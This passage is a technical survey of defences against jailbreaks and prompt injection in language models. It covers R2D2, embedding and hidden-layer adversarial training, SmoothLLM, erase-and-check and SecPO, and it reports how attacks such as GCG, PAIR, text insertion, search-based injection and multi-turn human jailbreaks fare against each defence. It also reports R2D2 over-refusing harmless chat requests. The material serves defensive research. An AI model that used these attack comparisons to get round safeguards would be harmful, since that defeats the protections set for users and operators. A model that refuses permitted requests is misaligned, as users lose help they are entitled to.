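R2D2's loss has three parts, which make the harmful answer less likely, make a fixed refusal more likely, and train the model on ordinary conversations so that it stays useful. After training, GCG succeeded on 5.9% of harmful requests, compared with 31.8% for Llama 2 7B Chat and 30.2% for the 13B version. R2D2 reduced the success of every attack that Mazeika and colleagues tried, but by less for attacks unlike GCG, such as PAIR, in which a second language model rewrites the prompt after each failure.

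R2D2 also refuses too many harmless requests. Mazeika and colleagues reported only a small loss on a conversation test, where it scored 6.0 and a similar model scored 6.5. But Xhonneux and colleagues point out that researchers had been formatting prompts as chat messages in safety tests but not in some tests of usefulness. When they used the chat format for harmless requests too, R2D2 often refused them. They attribute these refusals to overfitting to the safety objective and to the grammar of the harmful training prompts.

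### Training on changed embeddings

A language model converts each token into an embedding, a list of numbers, before doing anything else with it. Embeddings are continuous, so PGD works on them. For a prompt of n tokens with embeddings of length k, Xhonneux and colleagues use the set

$$T(x) = \{\delta \in \mathbb{R}^{n\times k} : \|\delta_i\|_p \le \varepsilon \ \text{for every token } i\}$$

where δᵢ is the change to the embedding of token i. They use the ℓ2 norm and set ε to between 5% and 10% of the average size of an embedding. The attack looks for the change that makes a particular harmful answer ŷ most likely, and the model then trains to prefer a refusal y:

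$$\min_\theta\; -\,\mathbb{E}\big[\log f_\theta(y\mid x+\delta) - \log f_\theta(\hat y\mid x+\delta)\big]$$

f_θ is the probability the model assigns to an answer. A further loss on ordinary conversations keeps the model useful. This method is called CAT, for continuous adversarial training. A variant called CAPO replaces the loss on ordinary conversations with a penalty for moving away from the original model.

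CAT's ten attack steps take about 20 passes through the model (20F). R2D2 takes about 2,570F to find an attack, 128.5 times as many passes, and its whole training run takes 299 times as many passes as CAT's.

However, nobody can carry out the attack used in training by typing, because a shifted embedding usually matches no real token. Swapping one real token for another can also move an embedding much further than ε. The method therefore depends on robustness to small embedding shifts carrying over to attacks on text. Xhonneux and colleagues found that it did for five models with two to seven billion parameters and three kinds of text attack, with complete robustness in the best cases. They tested only 40 harmful requests, so a perfect score is still consistent with an attack that works about 7% of the time.

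Later work keeps the embedding attack but changes what the model trains on. *MixAT* combines this attack with rephrased prompts. *Information Theoretic Adversarial Training of Large Language Models* (Zhang, Birrell and colleagues, 2026) gives more weight to the examples that the model currently handles worst. *Understanding and Improving Continuous Adversarial Training for LLMs via In-context Learning Theory* (Fu and Wang, 2026) also attributes the method's efficiency to PGD, since finding strong jailbreak prompts makes training on text slow.

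### Hidden layers and the low-rank method

Latent adversarial training runs PGD on the hidden state, the numbers that one layer passes to the next, rather than on the embeddings. The backward pass can stop at the attacked layer, which saves some computation.

He, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *Efficient LLM Adversarial Training via Low-Rank Defense and Circuit-Guided Surrogates*, try to reduce the computation further. They freeze the model and train only a small module that corrects the hidden state at one layer. The module is "low-rank" because it can change the state in only 64 directions. They also run the attack on a smaller copy of the model, which omits the quarter of neurons that matter least to the loss, and apply the resulting change to the full model.

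The methods were tested on language models turned into classifiers. The table gives results for Llama-3.1-8B on IMDB, a collection of film reviews that the model labels as positive or negative. The attacker adds ten tokens to the end of a review, choosing them either at random over 500 attempts or with ten rounds of GCG. One forward pass on a 512-token example takes about 7.7 trillion operations.

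| Training | Trillion operations per example | In forward passes | Clean accuracy | Random tokens succeed | GCG succeeds |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No defence | – | – | 98% | 93% | 97% |
| R2D2 | 3,750 | 488F | 100% | 8% | 58% |
| Embeddings (CAT) | 185 | 24F | 98% | 1% | 8% |
| Hidden layer, all weights | 167 | 22F | 95% | 0% | 2% |
| Hidden layer, low-rank | 140 | 18F | 98% | 5% | 15% |

R2D2 does badly here against GCG, the attack it trained on, but He and colleagues gave it only five rounds of 200 attacks found by search and say that more rounds could improve it. On two smaller models, R2D2 took five to six times as much computation as hidden-layer training. GCG succeeded 35% and 19% of the time against the models trained with R2D2, compared with 10% and 14% against those given hidden-layer training.

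Across the three models, the low-rank method took 29.6% less computation on average than full hidden-layer training, with savings ranging from 16% on Llama-3.1-8B to 41%. The study reports 140 trillion operations for Llama-3.1-8B, which matches the result of its own formula for computation when no neurons are removed, so the figure seems to leave out the benefit of the smaller copy. Memory use fell more than computation did. On Qwen-2.5-3B, peak memory dropped from 56 GB to 15 GB, while each step took only 13% less time.

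The savings depend on several settings. With four directions instead of 64, GCG succeeded 94% of the time on Llama-3.1-8B. On Pythia-1.4B, removing a quarter of the neurons raised GCG's success rate from 26% to 33%, but removing half raised it to 89%. When the module corrected only the last token, 61% of attacks succeeded, compared with 26% when it corrected the last 20, because the attacked tokens before the last one still influence the answer.

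Text-level training remained strongest on PasswordMatch, an artificial task based on an online game about prompt injection. GCG succeeded against Pythia-1.4B 92% of the time with no defence, 88% after full hidden-layer training, 52% after low-rank training and 4% after R2D2. The prompts are only 12 to 20 tokens long, so ten added tokens can make up nearly half of the model's input. He et al. conclude that training on hidden states transfers poorly when the attacker's text is about as long as the prompt. On a spam-detection task with longer inputs, the low-rank method did slightly better than R2D2, with attacks succeeding 8% of the time compared with 11%.

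All these results are for classifiers, with 100 attacked examples per task. He and colleagues acknowledge that they did not test attacks designed around the module's position, so the low-rank figures may be too favourable.

### Training against token changes did not stop inserted text

Tamber, Oyarhoseini and Lin (2026), in *Unifying Adversarial Robustness and Training Across Text Scoring Models*, studied models that score text. Retrievers and rerankers score how well a passage answers a search query, and reward models score a chatbot's answers during its training. It is clear when an attack on a score has succeeded, for example when an irrelevant passage ranks first, but success is harder to judge for a chatbot because it can give a harmful answer in many ways.

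They attacked each model by altering existing text and by inserting new text. The inserted text was either an unrelated sentence, which should never raise a score, or the search query itself, pasted into an irrelevant passage. The table gives results for rerankers. More token swaps mean the attacker had to work harder, and failed attacks count as 512 swaps.

| Training | Average swaps needed | Unrelated sentence raises the score | Inserted query puts passage first |
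|---|---|---|---|
| No adversarial training | 62 | 21.1% | 3.08% |
| Token swaps | 178 | 21.8% | 2.96% |
| Embedding changes | 76 | 20.1% | 3.29% |
| Inserted text | 52 | 0.20% | 0.03% |
| Combined | 151 | 0.32% | 0.03% |

Training on token swaps nearly tripled the number of swaps an attacker needed but gave no real protection against insertion attacks. Training on embedding changes protected no better against insertion. Training on inserted text almost eliminated insertion attacks but made token-swap attacks slightly easier. Embedding changes and GCG-style token swaps are the usual training methods for language models, so a developer who uses only those may miss insertion, a simple attack that needs no access to the model.

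In reward models, robustness to one kind of attack carried over better to another. Training on inserted text raised the average number of swaps needed to fool the model from 94 to 142, more than training on embedding changes did. But even without this training, inserting an unrelated sentence fooled the reward model only 2.33% of the time.

Combining the methods gave the broadest protection, with little or no loss of accuracy on clean text. The combined training took 20 GPU hours on H100 cards for the retriever, 160 for the reranker and 36 for the reward model. Testing a single reward model against one kind of token swap took another 24.

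Even after combined training, an attacker who swapped words while keeping the text fairly readable eventually succeeded more than 90% of the time against all three kinds of model. The attacker could score 256 candidates at each of 512 steps, about 131,000 in total. Tamber and colleagues warn that a smaller attack budget would have made the defences look much better than they are.

### Smoothing a prompt by altering its characters

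*Provable Defense Framework for LLM Jailbreaks via Noise-Augumented Alignment* (2026) points out that Gaussian noise has no direct meaning for tokens, because a token plus a small random number is not a token. SmoothLLM, which Robey and colleagues proposed in 2023, changes random characters instead. It makes several copies of the prompt, alters each one, collects the model's answers and returns one that agrees with the majority. The idea is that an adversarial string found by search stops working when a few characters change, while an ordinary request survives a few typos.

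The model needs no retraining. According to *Algorithms for Adversarially Robust Deep Learning*, one extra query can make attacks up to 20 times less successful, with a modest loss of ordinary performance. The operator generates one answer per copy, so ten copies take about ten times as much computation as no defence.

SmoothLLM's guarantee rests on an assumption called k-instability, which holds that an attack always fails once at least k of its characters have changed. Suppose a prompt has 200 characters, the attacker wrote the last 100, and each copy changes four characters at random. If the attack fails after two changes to its own characters, one copy defeats it with a probability of 69%. Writing a for that probability, the chance that most of N copies defeat the attack is

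$$\sum_{i>N/2}\binom{N}{i}\,a^{i}(1-a)^{N-i}$$

which gives 91% for 11 copies and over 99.9% for 101.

*Towards Realistic Guarantees* (2025) reports that the assumption rarely holds in practice. In tests with GCG and PAIR, attack success fell gradually as more characters changed, without dropping to zero at any particular number. The paper therefore allows an attack to survive k or more changes with some probability, also written ε. In the example above, an ε of 20% lowers the guaranteed chance that one copy defeats the attack to 55%, and the guaranteed chance that the vote of 11 copies does so to 64%. With an ε of 30%, the figure for one copy is only 48%. The guarantee then fails altogether, and extra copies make the bound worse.

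SmoothLLM's certificate relies on a value of ε that comes from attacks someone has already tried, so it is much weaker than the certificate for images, which doesn't depend on the method of attack. An attacker who knows about SmoothLLM can search for prompts that still work after random character changes, but must run the model on several altered copies of the prompt at each step. A prompt reworded in plain language may still work without this search, because models can understand text with a few errors.

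Some models also accept images, and the original Gaussian method still applies to that part of the input. *Randomized Smoothing Meets Vision-Language Models* (2025) certifies models against altered images but not altered text. It describes the usual tens to hundreds of thousands of noisy copies as impractical for large models. At one second per answer, 100,000 copies would take 28 hours. The paper therefore studies how much of the certified radius remains with fewer copies.

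### Erase-and-check

In 2023, Aounon Kumar and colleagues proposed erase-and-check, a defence that gives an exact guarantee for added text. It uses a safety filter, a model that labels a prompt as harmful or harmless. Erase-and-check deletes tokens from the prompt in every way the threat model requires and runs the filter on each result. It rejects the prompt if the filter flags the full version or any shortened one.

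Suppose the attacker may add up to 20 tokens to the end of a harmful request. The program runs a filter on the full prompt, then on the prompt without its last token, without its last two, and so on up to 20, which makes 21 checks. One of these versions is the original request, so if the filter flags the original as harmful, the program will detect it whatever suffix of up to 20 tokens the attacker adds. This guarantee doesn't rely on random sampling.

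The number of checks rises quickly when the attacker's tokens could be anywhere. If up to m tokens in a prompt of n tokens may be the attacker's, the program has to check

$$\sum_{i=0}^{m}\binom{n}{i}$$

versions. For n = 100 and m = 3, that is 1 + 100 + 4,950 + 161,700 = 166,751. The last column assumes a filter that handles 1,000 prompts a second.

| Where the attacker's tokens may be, in a 100-token prompt | Checks | Time |
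|---|---|---|
| Up to 20 at the end | 21 | 0.02 seconds |
| One block of up to 20, anywhere | 1,811 | 1.8 seconds |
| Up to 3, anywhere | 166,751 | 2.8 minutes |
| Up to 5, anywhere | 79,375,496 | 22 hours |

Honest users' prompts need the most checking, because the program can stop as soon as the filter flags one version of a harmful prompt but has to finish every check before accepting a harmless one. Each check is also another chance for a false alarm. If the filter wrongly flagged one version in a thousand, independently each time, 21 checks would reject 2.1% of harmless prompts and 166,751 checks would reject nearly all of them. The real rate should be lower because the filter tends to make the same mistakes on nearly identical prompts, but deleting a word such as "not" can turn a harmless request into a harmful one that the filter should flag.

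Erase-and-check's guarantee covers only added tokens. If an attacker rewords the request, erasing tokens won't recover the original, and an attacker who spreads the request over several messages may never send a version that the filter would flag. The guarantee is also limited by how well the filter detects plain harmful requests.

### Defences under adaptive and multi-turn attacks

Recent work on prompt injection shows that a defence's measured robustness can depend heavily on the attack used to test it. Meta-SecAlign, a defence that trains models on simple injected instructions, limited the success rate of six fixed attack templates to 1.8% on Llama-3.1-8B. Chen and colleagues then used search programs that made 800 attempts at each example, adjusting the injected text after each failure. These attacks succeeded 84.6% and 89.1% of the time against the same model.

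Chen and colleagues' own defence trains on stronger attacks. For each training example, a language model proposes eight injections, the model in training answers them, and a judge model scores how far each answer follows the injected instruction. The program keeps the best injection and runs this process 30 times, making 240 attempts per example. With 19,157 examples, the model in training generates about 4.6 million answers. Training Llama-3.1-8B this way took 18 hours on 16 H200 cards, or 288 GPU hours, not counting the commercial models that proposed and judged the attacks.

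They also changed the loss. Meta-SecAlign uses direct preference optimisation (DPO), which rewards a good answer over a bad one and penalises the model for moving away from its original version. But the original version follows injected instructions, so the penalty protects the behaviour the developer wants to remove. SecPO compares the new model's answer to the attacked input with the original model's answer to the clean input:

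$$r(y) = \log \pi_\theta(y\mid x') - \log \pi_0(y\mid x), \qquad \text{loss} = -\log \mathrm{s}\big(\beta\,[\,r(y_w) - r(y_l)\,]\big)$$

Here x is the clean input, x′ the attacked input, π_θ the model in training and π₀ the original model, so r(y) compares how likely an answer y is under the two models. The answer to the user's request is y_w, the answer to the injected request is y_l, and s is the logistic function, which maps any number to a value between 0 and 1. The weight β is 0.1. The effect is to put more weight on examples where the injection had swayed the original model. CAPO had already used the clean prompt for its original model, because training became unstable otherwise.

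The table gives attack success rates. The search attacks had 800 attempts per example. The trained attacker is a language model trained with reinforcement learning to attack each defended model, and it had ten attempts per example.

| Model and attack | No defence | Meta-SecAlign | SecPO with adversarial training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B, genetic search | 100.0% | 89.1% | 12.3% |
| Llama-3.1-8B, tree search | 100.0% | 84.6% | 12.2% |
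| Llama-3.1-8B, trained attacker | 98.7% | 95.1% | 7.0% |
| Qwen3.6-27B, genetic search | 100.0% | 93.7% | 13.3% |
| Qwen3.6-27B, genetic search on tasks with tools | 81.3% | 78.8% | 8.8% |

None of these attacks appeared in training, and performance on ordinary tasks hardly changed. This is much better evidence for adversarial training on text than R2D2 provided. But the last row covers 80 examples, so 8.8% means seven successful attacks. The team that built the defence also ran the tests. Outside researchers have often found stronger attacks on published image defences, and the same could happen here. The main threat model also assumes that the attacker can't see the model's weights and that the system labels untrusted text correctly.

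Attacks over several steps have received less testing. On 123 tasks in which the attacker had placed instructions in at least two places, injections succeeded four times against SecPO and 41 times against Meta-SecAlign. Those injections were fixed in advance, so the result does not show what an attacker could achieve by reacting to the model's answers. In 2024, Nathaniel Li and colleagues had people attempt jailbreaks over several turns, reacting to the model's answers. They succeeded on more than 70% of requests against defences with reported attack success rates in the single digits under automated single-turn attacks. The defences tested included latent adversarial training.

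### Attack compute and defence compute

An attack success rate means little unless the attacker's effort is also reported. Researchers usually measure effort by counting queries, but the computation per query can vary greatly. A GCG step that tries 128 swaps takes about 130F, while pasting a request into a ready-made template takes almost no computation. *Risk Under Pressure* (2026) therefore measures effort in arithmetic operations, for ten models and three kinds of attack.

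Larger models were harder to attack with gradients but not much harder to attack with templates. Further safety training did not always raise the computation an attacker needed. Within a single model, some categories of harm took about five times as much computation to elicit as others, so a model that is hard to attack on average may still be easy to attack in some categories. Attackers could also use less computation by developing an attack on one model and using it on another.

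In 2024, Howe and colleagues compared how much attackers and defenders gain from extra compute, using classifiers like those of He and colleagues. Attacks succeeded steadily more often as attackers used more compute, even against adversarially trained models. Extra compute helped attackers more than defenders in every model studied, although the trend suggested that much larger models might eventually favour the defender.

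The defender also has to prepare for every possible target in advance, while an attacker needs only one. SecPO's training run generated about 4.6 million answers to attacks, roughly 5,700 times as many as an attacker generates in 800 attempts. But the defender trains once, while the attacker has to start again for each new target unless the attack transfers. At a success rate of 12%, an attacker who makes 800 attempts on each target needs about 6,500 attempts per success. That may deter a spammer, but probably not someone who wants one company's passwords.

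### How defenders reply

Defenders argue that a model does not have to withstand every attack alone. Chen and colleagues point out that their training works alongside measures outside the model, such as filters on untrusted text and limits on what an agent may do. A limit on failed attempts would also help, since attacks that need hundreds of tries are easier to notice than attacks that work on the first try.

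Developers can also retrain quickly whenever a new attack appears. Chen and colleagues saved the attacks they had found while training Llama-3.1-8B and used them to train Qwen3.6-27B, which took seven hours on eight H200 cards, or 56 GPU hours. A developer who already has examples of a new attack could therefore update a fairly large model within a day. The saved attacks worked well on a different model, as the table shows, so the developer doesn't have to repeat the search for every model.

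Retraining a separate filter is faster still. In 2024, Alwin Peng and colleagues took one example of each new kind of jailbreak, used a language model to generate many similar ones, and trained a filter on them. Attack success fell more than 240-fold on jailbreaks of the same kind and more than 15-fold on less similar ones.

Both approaches require the defender to see the attack first. An attacker who uses a new method sparingly may go unnoticed for a long time, and anyone who has downloaded an open model can keep attacking the old version. The new training data also has to include old attacks, because image classifiers lost much of their earlier robustness when developers fine-tuned them only on the newest attack. It has to include harmless requests too, because a model can easily learn to refuse ordinary questions, as R2D2 did.
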